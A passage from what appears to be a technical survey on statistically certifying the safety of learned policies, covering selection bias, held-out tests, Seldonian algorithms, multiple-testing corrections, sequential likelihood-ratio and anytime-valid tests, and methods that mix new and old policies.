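The earlier 200-round test with a 5% limit accepts a policy that has 4 or fewer violations. A policy with a true rate of 5% averages 10 violations and passes with a probability of 2.6%. Among 100 such policies, the lowest count is usually 3 or 4, and the chance that at least one passes is 93%. A policy with 3 violations has an upper bound of 3.8%, so it appears to be well within the limit, but its true rate is still 5% and it would average 10 violations in another 200 rounds.

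A search for the lowest cost favours policies whose upper bounds came out too low, so invalid bounds are much more common among the policies it selects than among all candidates.

### Training is also a search

Training even a single network is a search over policies, because it adjusts the network thousands of times and keeps the changes that improve its score on the training data. The final policy is therefore the one that looks best on that data among a huge number of policies, most of which nobody recorded.

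With logged data, a search can even produce a perfect record by chance. Suppose each logged round contains one decision, and the old software chose between braking and swerving by tossing a fair coin. No two situations in the log are alike, and 10% of rounds violate the rule whichever action the robot takes. A large network could learn to repeat the logged action in every round without a violation and take the other action in the rest. Every violating round then has an importance weight of 0, so the estimated violation rate is zero, but the policy still violates the rule in 10% of new rounds. The average weight would be about 1.8 instead of 1, which a careful verifier would notice. However, a network that repeated the action in only five ninths of the rounds without violations would bring the average back to 1 while keeping the estimate at zero.

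### Rejection after a search

If a company submits one policy that it fixed before the test, the verifier can reject it without any correction, because only one lower bound could be wrong.

Rejecting the best-looking of many candidates is also valid when every candidate has the same number of runs. If the lower bound of the candidate with the fewest violations is above the limit, so is the lower bound of every other candidate. The rejection can then be wrong only if some candidate is safe, and the test wrongly rejects that particular candidate with probability at most δ, however many candidates there are.

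This protection disappears if the verifier searches for the worst-looking candidate. With 100 policies exactly at the limit, the chance of wrongly rejecting at least one is again up to 99.4%.

### A held-out safety test

The simplest remedy is to choose the policy with one part of the data and test it with the rest. Thomas and colleagues built their 2015 policy-improvement algorithm this way. They point out that even a search over two policies can double the error rate if all the data serve to test both. Their algorithm, which certifies a minimum return, works as follows:

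1. Put one fifth of the runs in a training set and four fifths in a test set.
2. For each policy in the search, use the training set to predict the lower bound on return that the test set would give.
3. If the predicted bound meets the required minimum, score the policy by its estimated return. Otherwise, score it by the predicted bound.
4. Take the policy with the highest score as the only candidate.
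5. Compute the candidate's lower bound from the test set. If it meets the minimum, output the policy, and otherwise output "No Solution Found".

The test runs did not influence which policy the search chose, so the candidate is fixed with respect to those runs. If it is unsafe, the test accepts it with probability at most δ, regardless of the number of candidates or the training method.

Using separate rounds to choose the policy leaves fewer for testing it. Suppose the company can run 1,000 rounds, the limit on the violation rate is 2%, and it uses 200 rounds to choose a policy and 800 to test it. The policy is then accepted if the test shows at most 9 violations, and a policy with a true violation rate of 1% passes 72% of the time. If all 1,000 rounds were used for testing, it would pass 79% of the time.

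Thomas and colleagues also found that, when the training set was small, the search tended to pick a policy that looked excellent but failed the test. They therefore restricted the search to mixtures of the old policy and a new one. If the old policy takes an action with probability 0.4, an equal mixture must take it with probability between 0.2 and 0.7. They chose the proportions by cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the training set to check the choice. On the mountain-car problem, this reduced the data needed for a guaranteed improvement from 900 runs to 400.

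They also ran the algorithm repeatedly, collecting new runs with each policy it accepted. The guarantee holds for each round separately, so over k rounds the chance of accepting at least one bad policy can be as high as kδ. In their experiments they kept old test runs for later tests, although those runs had influenced which policy collected the next training data. They considered the resulting bias small compared with the benefit of a growing test set. The measured error rate was below 0.6% on mountain car and zero on two other problems, while the allowed rate was 5%. These results support their judgement for these problems, but their proof covers only the version that discards the test set after each accepted policy.

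A company that adjusts a failed policy and retests it on the same test set is also searching, and after enough attempts a policy will pass by luck.

### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas and colleagues generalised this design in the framework that they circulated in 2017 and published in 2019. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

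where a(D) is whatever the algorithm a returns from data D, and g is a measure of harm that is positive when the result is unacceptable. The requirement applies to the whole procedure, including its search, and not to a policy named in advance. The user chooses g and δ, and the designer has to make the guarantee hold.

In one experiment, they predicted the university grades of 43,303 students from nine entrance exams. The user required the average prediction errors for men and women to differ by at most 0.05 grade points. Three standard methods strongly overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian versions kept the difference within 0.05 with about 95% probability.

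In the diabetes simulation described earlier, the Seldonian algorithm found improvements with three to six months of data, counting each day as one run. It returned no harmful policy in 200 trials, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 1.5% on its failure rate in that simulation.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the design to language models. They trained one network to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is, both from human comparisons of pairs of answers. They then trained the language model to be helpful, subject to a deliberately strict limit on harm:

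average harm score + K × standard deviation ≤ τ,

where τ is the tolerated average. The extra term makes the model more likely to pass the later test. K is the sum of two t-test margins, one for the small batches used in training and one for the test set, which they multiplied by 4 and 2 because those values worked well. Finally, they computed an upper bound on average harm from held-out prompts and returned the model only if the bound was within the limit.

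In 30 repetitions with a small model, 1,000 training prompts and δ = 0.1, the procedure never returned an unsafe model. With no failures in 30 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, just below the permitted 10%. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials show that the strict training limit worked, not whether the test would have rejected an unsafe model.

In another experiment, they trained a larger model on 72,000 samples, reserved 4,000 for the test and tried five values of τ. Their method returned a safe model at all five. An earlier method without the extra margin or the final test returned unsafe models at the two strictest values. They ran only one trial per value, which is too few to establish a failure rate for either method.

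The test set here was about 5% of the data, compared with 80% in the 2015 algorithm. Training a language model takes a lot of data, whereas at δ = 0.1 a t-test with 4,000 samples has a margin of only 2% of the standard deviation. That margin assumes that the average is normally distributed, which is risky for an upper bound on cost if rare answers can have very high harm scores. Chittepu and colleagues describe a version that uses Hoeffding's inequality instead.

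### Dividing the error level among the candidates

With a union bound (the Bonferroni correction), the verifier can use all the data for both choosing and testing. If the verifier computes an upper bound for each of K candidates at error level δ/K, all K bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The company can then pick any candidate that passes, for any reason. The rejection tests for several requirements divide the error level in the same way.

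For a limit of 5% and δ = 0.05, the number of clean runs per candidate is ln(0.05/K)/ln(0.95), rounded up:

| Candidates | Clean runs per candidate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59 |
| 10 | 104 |
| 100 | 149 |
| 1,000 | 194 |
| 1,000,000 | 328 |

Multiplying the number of candidates by ten adds only about 45 runs. If all the candidates share one log, no other extra runs are needed. If each candidate needs its own fresh runs, 100 candidates need 14,900, and choosing one with a few runs and then giving it a held-out test takes far fewer runs.

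The correction reduces power more noticeably when safe policies do violate the rule now and then. With 1,000 rounds per candidate and a limit of 2%, the results for a policy with a true rate of 1% are:

| Candidates | Accept at | Chance that this policy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 or fewer | 79% |
| 10 | 9 or fewer | 46% |
| 100 | 6 or fewer | 13% |

This is a serious problem for a company with only one good policy among 100. It matters much less if all 100 have a true rate of 1%, because about 13 of them pass on average and the company needs only one.

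The candidate count K must include every policy that the company might have submitted, including those it discarded after seeing their results. The union bound is stricter than necessary when candidates behave alike on a shared log, because their bounds then tend to fail together. For example, it corrects for 100 policies even when all 100 are copies of the same policy and need no correction.

### Testing in a fixed order

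The verifier can avoid dividing δ among the candidates by testing them in an order fixed before seeing the data. *Learn then Test* (2021), by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, provides a general framework for such methods. It frames risk control as multiple hypothesis testing, where the null hypothesis for each possible setting of a system is that the setting's risk exceeds the limit.

Fixed-sequence testing starts with the setting that seems most likely to pass and tests each one at the full δ. It stops at the first failure and certifies the last setting that passed. Suppose the delivery robot has a speed limiter, the violation limit is 5%, and each speed gets 200 rounds:

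| Top speed | Violations | Result at full δ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 km/h | 0 | pass |
| 4 km/h | 1 | pass |
| 5 km/h | 2 | pass |
| 6 km/h | 2 | pass |
| 7 km/h | 4 | pass |
| 8 km/h | 7 | stop |

The verifier certifies 7 km/h. If the company had planned to test ten speeds with a union bound, the cut-off would have been 2 violations and the highest certified speed would have been 6 km/h.

The stopping rule makes a correction unnecessary. The verifier must pass the first speed in the order that truly exceeds the limit before it can certify that speed or any later one, and the probability of passing it is at most δ. The proof doesn't assume that higher speeds are more dangerous. If they are not, the only risk is that the verifier stops too early.

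With a fixed order, one unlucky test ends the search. If the robot at 3 km/h had a true violation rate of 2.5%, it would fail the 200-round test 56% of the time, and the verifier would then certify nothing. Even if the robot had only 3 violations at 9 km/h, that speed would get no certificate, because testing stopped at 8 km/h. When there is no natural order, the verifier can learn one from separate data. The software library MAPIE offers this as "split fixed sequence testing", which again uses some data for choosing.

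### Certified Safety Curation

Haroon and Fleming used fixed-sequence testing to choose training data for policies in fifteen simulated tasks. They first trained a network on pairs of short clips, labeled only by which clip was safer, and used it to score every recorded run. They then had to determine how many of the top-scoring runs to keep while limiting the unsafe share to 25%, with δ = 10%.

The procedure tests twelve selections in order, from the top 15% of runs to the top 70%, using 200 randomly drawn runs with safety labels. About 30 of the labelled runs fall in the top 15%, and that selection passes if no more than about 4 of them are unsafe. If this first selection fails, the procedure gives no certificate.

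The table covers the four tasks that received a certificate in the main experiment. Its two percentage columns come from the 6,000 fresh samples per task described earlier:

| Task | Samples that led to a certificate | Certified selections that were over 25% unsafe | Labels needed for a certificate half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 7% | 140 |
| Walker2d | 49% | under 1% | 203 |
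| CarGoal1 | 33% | 13% | 318 |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 20% | 501 |

Across these four tasks, about 8% of the certified selections were unsafe. On tasks where certificates were very rare, the share reached 100%, for the base-rate reason given earlier. The chance that a sample produces a certificate and the certificate is wrong, which δ limits, was at most 7.8% in any setting tested.

The last column depends on what share of the best-scoring runs is unsafe. In the selection with the lowest unsafe share, that share is 12.7 percentage points below the 25% target on PointGoal1 and 6.1 points below it on HalfCheetah. If every selection is more than 25% unsafe, more labels don't help.

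Replacing the fixed order with a union bound, which divides δ among the twelve selections, reduced the certification rate on PointGoal1 from 65% to 30%. Holm's method, which relaxes the correction after each pass, did no better. It tests the strongest candidate at δ/K, as the union bound does, so the first certificate is no easier to get.

The certificate covers only the training data, so the resulting policy can still exceed its cost limit. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, below the 25% target, although the procedure had not certified this selection. The policy trained to imitate them had an average cost of 58.9 against a limit of 20. Even training sets with no unsafe runs produced policies over the limit on three of twenty tasks. An imitating policy makes small errors, which can lead it into situations that the recorded runs never reached. A policy can also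 stay within its limit when many of its training runs were unsafe. On the CarRun task, 54% of all runs were unsafe, but a policy that imitated all of them had an average cost of 0.7 against a limit of 10.

Clean data often helped. Haroon and Fleming trained a different learning method on certified selections of data from the four tasks, and all 36 resulting policies met their cost limits. When trained on all the data, the same method had an average cost of about 37 on the two navigation tasks, where the limit was 25. However, they had to run a finished policy to certify it. Bounds on average cost from fresh runs certified all the trained versions on ten of the fifteen tasks.

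### Bounds for a whole class of policies

A uniform bound holds for every policy in a class at once, so it remains valid for whichever one a search picks. The union bound provides one for any finite list of policies. In principle it also covers neural networks, because a computer can store only finitely many of them. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. By the clean-run formula, certifying a 5% limit for all of them would take about 432 million clean runs, compared with 59 for a single policy fixed in advance.

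In *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Bai and Wang (2020) derived better bounds for problems with a limited number of situations, all of which the log records. They fit a model of the environment to the log and use it to estimate the return of every policy, aiming for all the estimates to be within ε of the true returns at once. The number of logged runs needed for this depends on the horizon H, the number of situations S, and d, the smallest nonzero probability with which the logging policy produces any situation and action at a given step.

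The last column gives each formula's value for 20 steps, 1,000 situations and two actions, with ε = 1 and d = 1/2,000. The return can range from 0 to 20, and 1/2,000 is the best possible value of d when every situation can occur at every step. The formulas leave out constants and logarithms, so only the ratios between rows are meaningful.

| Policies covered | Runs needed, in order of magnitude | Example |
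|---|---|---|
| One fixed policy | H² / dε² | 800,000 |
| Policies close to the best one in the fitted model | H³ / dε² | 16 million |
| All policies without random choices | H³S / dε² | 16 billion |
| All policies | H⁴S / dε² | 320 billion |

Covering all policies that make no random choices takes HS, or 20,000, times as much data as covering one. Counting the policies suggests the same factor. With two actions, such a policy makes one of two choices for each of 1,000 situations at each of 20 steps, so there are 2²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ policies. The data a union bound requires grows with the logarithm of that number, which is proportional to HS.

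The second row needs far less data because it covers only policies whose return in the fitted model is almost as high as the best. A policy chosen to maximise return within a cost limit may not be among them, and the row gives no bound on that policy's cost. The logging policy must also visit every situation that any policy could reach. A delivery robot, for example, would have to drive into every place where it might be dangerous.

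Yin and colleagues point out that with a uniform bound, one log can support both learning and evaluation without being split. This is valuable in theory, but a held-out test needs much less data to certify a single trained policy, and it works even when there are many situations.

### Stable selection without splitting

Cho and colleagues use all the data for both choosing and testing, but limit how much the choice can depend on any one observation. They call a selection method ε-stable if replacing one observation changes the probability of any set of outcomes by a factor of at most e^ε. The idea comes from differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any individual.

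Their method, SNPL, starts from a finite list of policies and a baseline. It proceeds in four steps:

1. For each policy, compute a lower bound on how comfortably it meets each guardrail, and keep the lowest of these.
2. Add random noise to that bound and compare it with zero plus separate noise. Keep the policy if it passes.
3. Stop after keeping ten policies, or at the end of the list.
4. Recompute the bounds without noise for the policies kept. Among those that meet every guardrail, choose the one with the best estimated result, or return the baseline if none does.

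Selection still requires a correction, but a small one. If ε = γ/√n, the final bounds must use a stricter error level,

δ′ = (δ − β) exp(−γ²/2 − γ√(ln(2/β)/2)),

where β is any number between 0 and δ. With their settings of δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, the best choice of β gives δ′ of about 0.081. The verifier then divides this among ten policies instead of the whole list.

The data came from a randomised trial of text messages with about 1.2 million observations. Cho and colleagues used most of these to construct 2,949 policies and kept about 13,000 for selection and testing. The guardrails required that the chosen policy not reduce user retention or raise message costs by more than half. For each sample size tested, they drew 300 samples with replacement from the 13,000 observations, and they treated the estimates from the full set as the truth. With 12,000 observations and guaranteed bounds, SNPL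 returned a new policy in 99.3% of samples, while a union bound over all policies and data splitting each did so in at most 34%. SNPL's average gain in retention was 150% higher than that of the best alternative, and it never returned a policy that broke a guardrail.

The ranking reversed on synthetic data with clearer differences between policies:

| Candidates | SNPL | Union bound | Splitting, 25% for choosing |
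|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 20% | 54% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 54% | 51% |
| 500 | 19% | 63% | 47% |

The figures show how often each method returned a new policy.

The likely explanation is the size of the noise. Under the paper's formulas and settings, the noise added to each policy's bound has an average size of about 3,200/√n. With 12,000 observations this is about 29, although the outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so the ten surviving policies are chosen almost at random. This works well if many policies on the list meet the guardrails, as was probably the case for the text messages, because SNPL then divides the error level among only ten policies, but it works badly if few do. Near-random selection would also explain why SNPL's success rate on the synthetic data hardly changed with the number of candidates.

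The experiment also left out a natural alternative. The policies had been constructed from more than a million observations separate from the 13,000. The company could have used those earlier observations to pick the most promising policy, then tested only that policy on all 13,000, without dividing the error level among candidates.

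## Collecting more data, and acting when the data do not decide

After an inconclusive verdict, a company will usually want to test again. Suppose it uses the test that certifies a 5% limit after 59 clean rounds. A policy with a true violation rate of 5% (strictly, a hair above it, so that accepting it is a mistake) passes with probability 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.85%. If the company repeats the test up to 20 times and submits the first pass, the chance of a certificate is

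1 − (1 − 0.0485)²⁰ = 63%.

The company can save time by abandoning each attempt at its first violation. It then needs about 390 rounds on average to get 59 clean ones in a row, which a fleet that drives 400 rounds a day would complete in a day.

This is optional stopping, which means using the results so far to choose when to end a test. Like a search over many policies, it makes false acceptance more likely by allowing repeated chances to pass. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* points out that extending a test that came close also gives a system that is worse than required another chance to pass by luck. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) raises the same objection to teams that watch a reliability dashboard and stop when it first looks good. If a verifier recomputed, after every run, a bound meant for a fixed sample size and kept testing until the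 policy passed, a policy exactly at the limit would be certain to pass eventually.

A company that may want to retest can divide δ among the attempts. With 20 attempts at δ/20, each needs 117 clean rounds instead of 59. If the company doesn't know how many attempts it will make, it can allot δ/2 to the first, δ/4 to the second and so on. The first then needs 72 clean rounds, and each later one needs 13 or 14 more than the one before. The company can also retest after an inconclusive result from the earlier 200-round test. That test accepts a policy just over the limit only 2.64% of the time, so a second test on fresh rounds can use the remaining 2.36 percentage points of δ, which requires 74 clean rounds.

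All these plans throw away the rounds from failed attempts. A sequential test keeps them.

### Wald's likelihood-ratio test

Abraham Wald published the standard sequential test in 1945. The verifier picks two violation rates, the limit b and a lower rate s at which a policy ought to pass quickly. After every run, it updates the ratio

Λ = (probability of the record at rate s) / (probability of the record at rate b).

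Each clean run multiplies Λ by (1 − s)/(1 − b), and each violating run by s/b. With b = 5% and s = 1%, these factors are 1.042 and 0.2. Testing stops as soon as Λ reaches an upper threshold A or a lower threshold B.

The thresholds follow from a short argument. Any record that ends at the upper threshold is at least A times as likely at rate s as at rate b. Adding up all such records gives

P(reach A; rate s) ≥ A × P(reach A; rate b).

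The left side is at most 1, so a policy at the limit reaches A with probability at most 1/A. By the same reasoning, a policy with rate s reaches B with probability at most B. The verifier can therefore bound the two error probabilities separately. Setting A to 20 and B to 0.05 keeps each at or below 5%.

With these settings, a policy is accepted after 73 clean rounds, and each violation adds another 39 clean rounds to that requirement. A policy with one violation therefore passes after 113 rounds in total, and one with two passes after 153. A policy with a true violation rate of 1% passes about 97% of the time, and the test takes about 115 rounds on average. A fixed-length test with similar error rates takes 208. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer rounds on average at the two chosen violation rates. *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) cites this property in its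 definition of the test.

Reaching the lower threshold, B, means that the record looks more like a rate of 5% than 1%, which is a reason to give up on a certificate but doesn't establish a violation. A policy with a rate of 2.5% is well within the limit, but its ratio has almost no tendency to rise or fall. The test takes about 160 rounds on average for such a policy and ends at B 46% of the time. To declare a violation, the verifier needs another ratio that compares a higher rate, say 10%, with the limit. Each violation doubles this ratio, each clean run multiplies it by 0.947, and the verifier rejects the policy when the ratio reaches 20. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) pairs two tests similarly, one for the developer's hypothesis and one for the auditor's.

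The verifier must also choose s, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* counts it as a drawback that the acceptance boundary depends on this choice. For a limit of 5%, the effect is:

| Rate s chosen for a safe policy | Clean runs needed to accept | Extra clean runs per violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59 | no number is enough |
| 1% | 73 | 39 |
| 2.5% | 116 | 27 |

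The choice affects the test's speed but not the bound on false acceptance, as long as the verifier chooses before the test begins. The 59-round test is the least cautious version because it is based on the assumption that a safe policy never violates the rule.

### Evidence that stays valid whenever the test stops

The bound on false acceptance rests on one property of the ratio. If the policy is at or over its limit, the next factor averages at most 1, whatever has happened so far. A quantity that starts at 1, never goes negative and has this property is a test supermartingale, and it behaves like the bettor's capital in the bounds on average cost. Ville's inequality limits how high it can climb:

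P(the capital ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ.

To see why, suppose a bettor quits the first time the capital reaches 1/δ. In a game with no advantage, the expected capital on quitting is at most 1. If the bettor reaches 1/δ with probability q, the expected capital is at least q/δ, so q is at most δ. Markov's inequality gives the same bound for a single moment fixed in advance, and Ville's inequality extends it to the whole test, as *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) explains.

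With a looser limit, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Suppose the robot may call for human help in at most half of its rounds, and the verifier sets s at 20%. A round without a call multiplies the capital by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and a round with a call multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for help | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
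| Capital | 1.60 | 2.56 | 1.02 | 1.64 | 2.62 | 4.19 | 6.71 | 10.74 | 17.18 | 27.49 |

With δ = 0.05, the verifier can accept after round 10. A test fixed in advance at eight rounds would have accepted the same record two rounds sooner, so in this case being able to check after every round delayed acceptance. Checking after every round is useful when a test is interrupted. If the money had run out after round 6, the verdict would have been inconclusive, but somebody else could have resumed the test later from a capital of 4.19.

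A verifier who stops this way should not report the observed rate as an estimate of the true rate. Testing ends when the record looks good, so the observed rate tends to be too low.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* checks an implementation of such a test by simulation. The requirement was a success rate above 80%, and the simulated agents succeeded exactly 80% of the time. With each of six stake sizes, the capital reached 20 in at most 4.71% of 8,000 sequences of 500 missions. In another trial, the capital crossed the threshold at the 14th mission, and the experimenters then entered 340 consecutive failures. The natural logarithm of the capital fell to −1,552. The acceptance is still formally valid because Ville's inequality applies to the highest capital reached, but no agent with a constant success rate above 80% would plausibly produce such a record.

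Confidence intervals can also stay valid after every sample. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples answers until an interval around the observed rate of false ones lies entirely on one side of the limit. Its margin after n answers, based on Hoeffding's inequality, is √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / 2n). With this margin, showing that the rate is below 5% takes 1,222 answers with none false, compared with 73 for the ratio above. The printed margin is slightly too narrow to hold for every n, because it allows an error probability of δ/k at the k-th doubling of the sample, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. This matters only for rates near 50%.

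### How soon a certificate can come

There is a limit to how early any valid test can stop. Let K be the average amount that one run adds to ln Λ when the policy's true rate is s. A test that takes N runs then ends with an average ln Λ of K × E[N]. If the test always accepts this safe policy in the end, its chance of accepting a policy at the limit is

P(accept; rate b) = E[1/Λ; rate s] ≥ exp(−K × E[N]).

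For this chance to be at most δ, the average number of runs must be at least ln(1/δ)/K. With a 5% limit and δ = 0.05, the minimum is about 121 runs for a policy at 1%, 375 at 2.5% and 2,660 at 4%.

Wang (2026), in *The Certification Exponent*, extends this reasoning to using logged data to certify that a new policy earns more than the logging policy. The logging policy may have memory, but the verifier must know its action probabilities. Wang considers every environment in which the new policy would be no better than the logging policy. These environments may respond to actions in any way, but the logging policy must choose its actions by the same rule as in the real one. Wang then measures how far the log each environment would produce is from the real log. The smallest of these distances is the exponent K*, which replaces K in the formula.

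Because of this restriction, the bettor can place fair bets on the logged actions as well as staking money on the new policy's weighted advantage. These fair bets earn nothing on average, but they offset losses and so allow a larger stake on the advantage. Wang shows that the corrections in a doubly robust estimate are fair bets of this kind, so changing the estimator never changes K*. A better estimator can bring a test closer to the minimum but not below it.

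In one set of experiments, a cue appeared in 10% of episodes, and the right final choice depended on whether the agent had seen it. Up to three irrelevant decisions came in between. With δ = 0.001, the median numbers of episodes over 100 repetitions were:

| Task | Minimum average | Wang's test | Betting on the weighted advantage alone | Capped bound of Thomas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
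| Cue, no delay | 25 | 31 | 52 | 1,024 |
| Cue, one irrelevant decision | 60 | 76 | 182 | 2,048 |
| Cue, two irrelevant decisions | 151 | 200 | 442 | 4,096 |
| Random decision tree | 2,349 | 3,647 | 8,474 | 65,536 |

The last column exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Wang checked that bound only at sample sizes that doubled each time. Even so, most of the gain comes from betting, and the extra bets on actions add a further factor of about two. Wang's full method has to list every possible episode, so it is practical only when there are at most a few thousand. A version that is faster to compute handles larger problems but certifies somewhat more slowly.

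Each irrelevant decision more than doubles the minimum number of episodes needed, because fewer logged episodes match the new policy at every step. For Jajoo's two lanes with 24 steps, Wang's formula gives a minimum of about 166,000 episodes at δ = 0.05.

Sometimes K* is zero, and no amount of logging helps. Wang generated 40 random problems in which the logging policy never took some of the new policy's actions. Certification was impossible in 26 of them, even though the new policy was better in 18 of those. A company should check whether K* is zero before collecting another month of logs.

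An extra assumption can shorten the wait, but it can lead to false certificates if it is wrong. When Wang's test assumed that the supposedly irrelevant decisions were irrelevant, the exponent rose by a factor of 13 for a delay of three decisions. The same test issued a false certificate every time in an environment that broke the assumption.

The results concern improvement over the logging policy, so they don't certify a limit on cost.

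### Robot trials saved by stopping early

Physical trials are where early stopping saves most. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, compare two robot policies by running both and multiplying the capital after the n-th pair of trials by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' scores between 0 and 1, and ξ is a stake chosen before the pair is run. They conclude that the new policy is better when the capital reaches 1/δ.

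They replayed recorded trials from an earlier study of five manipulation tasks in simulation and five on real robots. The original study ran every planned trial. Stopping at a decision with δ = 0.05, and counting undecided tasks in full, would have required:

| | Planned | Scored as success or failure | Scored by share of task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

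The middle column uses STEP, a test designed for success-or-failure scores, and the last column uses the new method. Early stopping alone saved 25–36% of the trials, and finer scoring raised this to 43–70%. The second gain comes partly from comparing how far policies get through a task on average, rather than how often they finish it. A policy that gets further on average may not finish more often, so a client who cares only about finished tasks can't use the last column.

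The older betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas would have needed 604 and 260 trials with the finer scores, so the new way of choosing ξ made little difference on these tasks. It helped more when scores varied widely. Telling two learning algorithms apart on a pole-balancing task took 267 trials of each instead of 677.

Snyder and colleagues state their main theorem as an upper bound on the probability that the new policy is no better, given that the test found it better. Their procedure is sound, but this wording repeats the common misreading of δ.

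### Collecting data where it is most informative

If the verifier can influence the next batch of data, it can learn more from the same number of runs. Suppose the new software sends the robot through the courtyard in half of its rounds and along the street in the other half. The cost of a round has a standard deviation of 10 in the courtyard and 1 on the street. The estimate of the average cost is most precise when each route's share of the rounds is proportional to its probability under the new software times its standard deviation, so ten rounds in eleven should go through the courtyard. This takes 40% fewer rounds than running the new software for the same precision.

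The courtyard may also be the dangerous route. Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024), in *SaVeR*, add a safety budget to this allocation. They assume that a baseline policy with a known safety value exists, and score safety so that higher is better. The total over all runs so far must stay above a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline would have achieved. The algorithm, also called SaVeR, works as follows:

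1. If the estimated budget is negative, run the baseline policy.
2. If the budget is not negative and the test is in its first √K of K runs, explore to learn how safe each action is.
3. Otherwise, take the actions whose outcomes contribute most to the uncertainty.

Sometimes no algorithm can both respect the budget and learn at the ideal speed. In the paper's example, the baseline action has a safety value of 0.5 and almost no variation in reward, a second action is slightly safer, and a third has a safety value of 0 and a reward variance of 0.25. If the judged policy takes all three equally often, the ideal allocation assigns 89% of the runs to the third action. With α = 10%, the budget allows at most 25%, even if every other run uses the safest action.

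When the problem is tractable, SaVeR's excess error over the best safe allocation shrinks as n^(−3/2), compared with 1/n for running the judged policy. The proof assumes the verifier knows how actions lead from one situation to the next, and that each situation can be reached by only one route. In simulations that included film recommendations with 30 actions, SaVeR had lower error than a method that alternated between the judged policy and the baseline. It also stayed within its safety budget in a 4 × 4 grid world where the single-route assumption does not hold.

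SaVeR limits the average harm done during data collection and estimates the policy's return, but it does not determine whether to accept or reject the policy. Its choice of actions depends on earlier results, so bounds that assume a fixed number of independent runs do not apply. The verifier could instead divide δ among the actions, compute a betting bound for each one, and combine the bounds using the new policy's action probabilities.

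### Keeping the old policy in doubtful cases

The company can always keep the old policy while the verdict is inconclusive. That adds no new risk, but the robot is only as safe as the old policy, which may have no certificate.

A less drastic option is to use the new policy only in situations where the data clearly favour it. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) develops this for choices between two actions, such as whether to give a treatment. The method finds the policy with the best estimated result and all others that do almost as well. It modifies each near-best policy to abstain wherever it disagrees with the best one, then picks the modified policy that does best on separate data. In that comparison, each abstention gets the score of a random guess plus a small bonus. The baseline policy then decides the cases left open, and a held-out test checks whether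 the combination beats the baseline.

Abstaining can make this test much more powerful. Suppose the new policy improves the outcome by 0.2 in a quarter of cases and makes no difference in the rest, and the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of 1. If the new policy overrides the baseline everywhere, a test at δ = 0.05 needs about 2,500 cases for 80% power. If it overrides the baseline only in the useful quarter, the test needs about 640 cases, because the two policies' results cancel exactly where they agree and add no noise.

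Sawarni and colleagues try several bonuses, since a larger bonus leads to more abstention. They return the first combination whose lower bound on the improvement is above zero, or the baseline if none passes. Testing continues after a failure, so they divide δ among the bonuses. With five bonuses, the margin is 2.33 standard errors instead of 1.64. In more than 2,000 simulated trials, the method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. With about 1,000 or more observations, it found improvements more often than the alternatives, but with 500 or fewer, it worked better to choose the best-looking policy and test it. The margin relies on the normal approximation, so the error level is approximate.

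### Mixing the new policy with the old

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit how much more often than the old policy π₀ the robot may take any action. The permitted policy is proportional to

min(π(a|s), β × π₀(a|s)),

where π is the new policy and β sets the cap. Suppose the old software swerves in 1% of situations and the new one in 50%, with braking as the only alternative. With β = 5, the computer draws an action from the new policy, always keeps a brake, and keeps a swerve only one time in ten. Otherwise it draws again. The resulting policy depends on β:

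| β | Probability of swerving |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% (the old policy) |
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 9% |
| 50 | 50% (the new policy) |

If a fifth of swerves break the safety rule and braking never does, β = 5 gives a violation rate of 1.8%, which is within a 2% limit, compared with 10% for the new policy alone. An action that the old policy never takes has a cap of zero, so the robot can't enter a courtyard that isn't in the log.

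To choose β, the method starts from the old policy and raises β step by step. At each step it reweights the recorded losses and adds one imaginary record with the largest possible loss. It stops before the weighted average exceeds the limit. Someone must first establish that the old policy is within the limit.

The average loss is guaranteed to be at most α + max(α, B − α) × ε. Here α is the limit, B is the largest possible loss, and ε is the average relative change in β when one record is swapped for another. The extra term can be substantial when the limit is low. With α = 2%, B = 1 and ε = 1%, the guarantee is 2.98%. In practice, Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights because the exact ones take too long to compute.

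In a test on designing sequences that resemble biological molecules, more than 80% of the proposals soon broke the constraints when the method was not used. With a loose limit, above 60%, the search found slightly better sequences than it did without the method, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations. Results at such loose limits are weak evidence of how the method would perform at 2%.

### Average risk is a weaker promise

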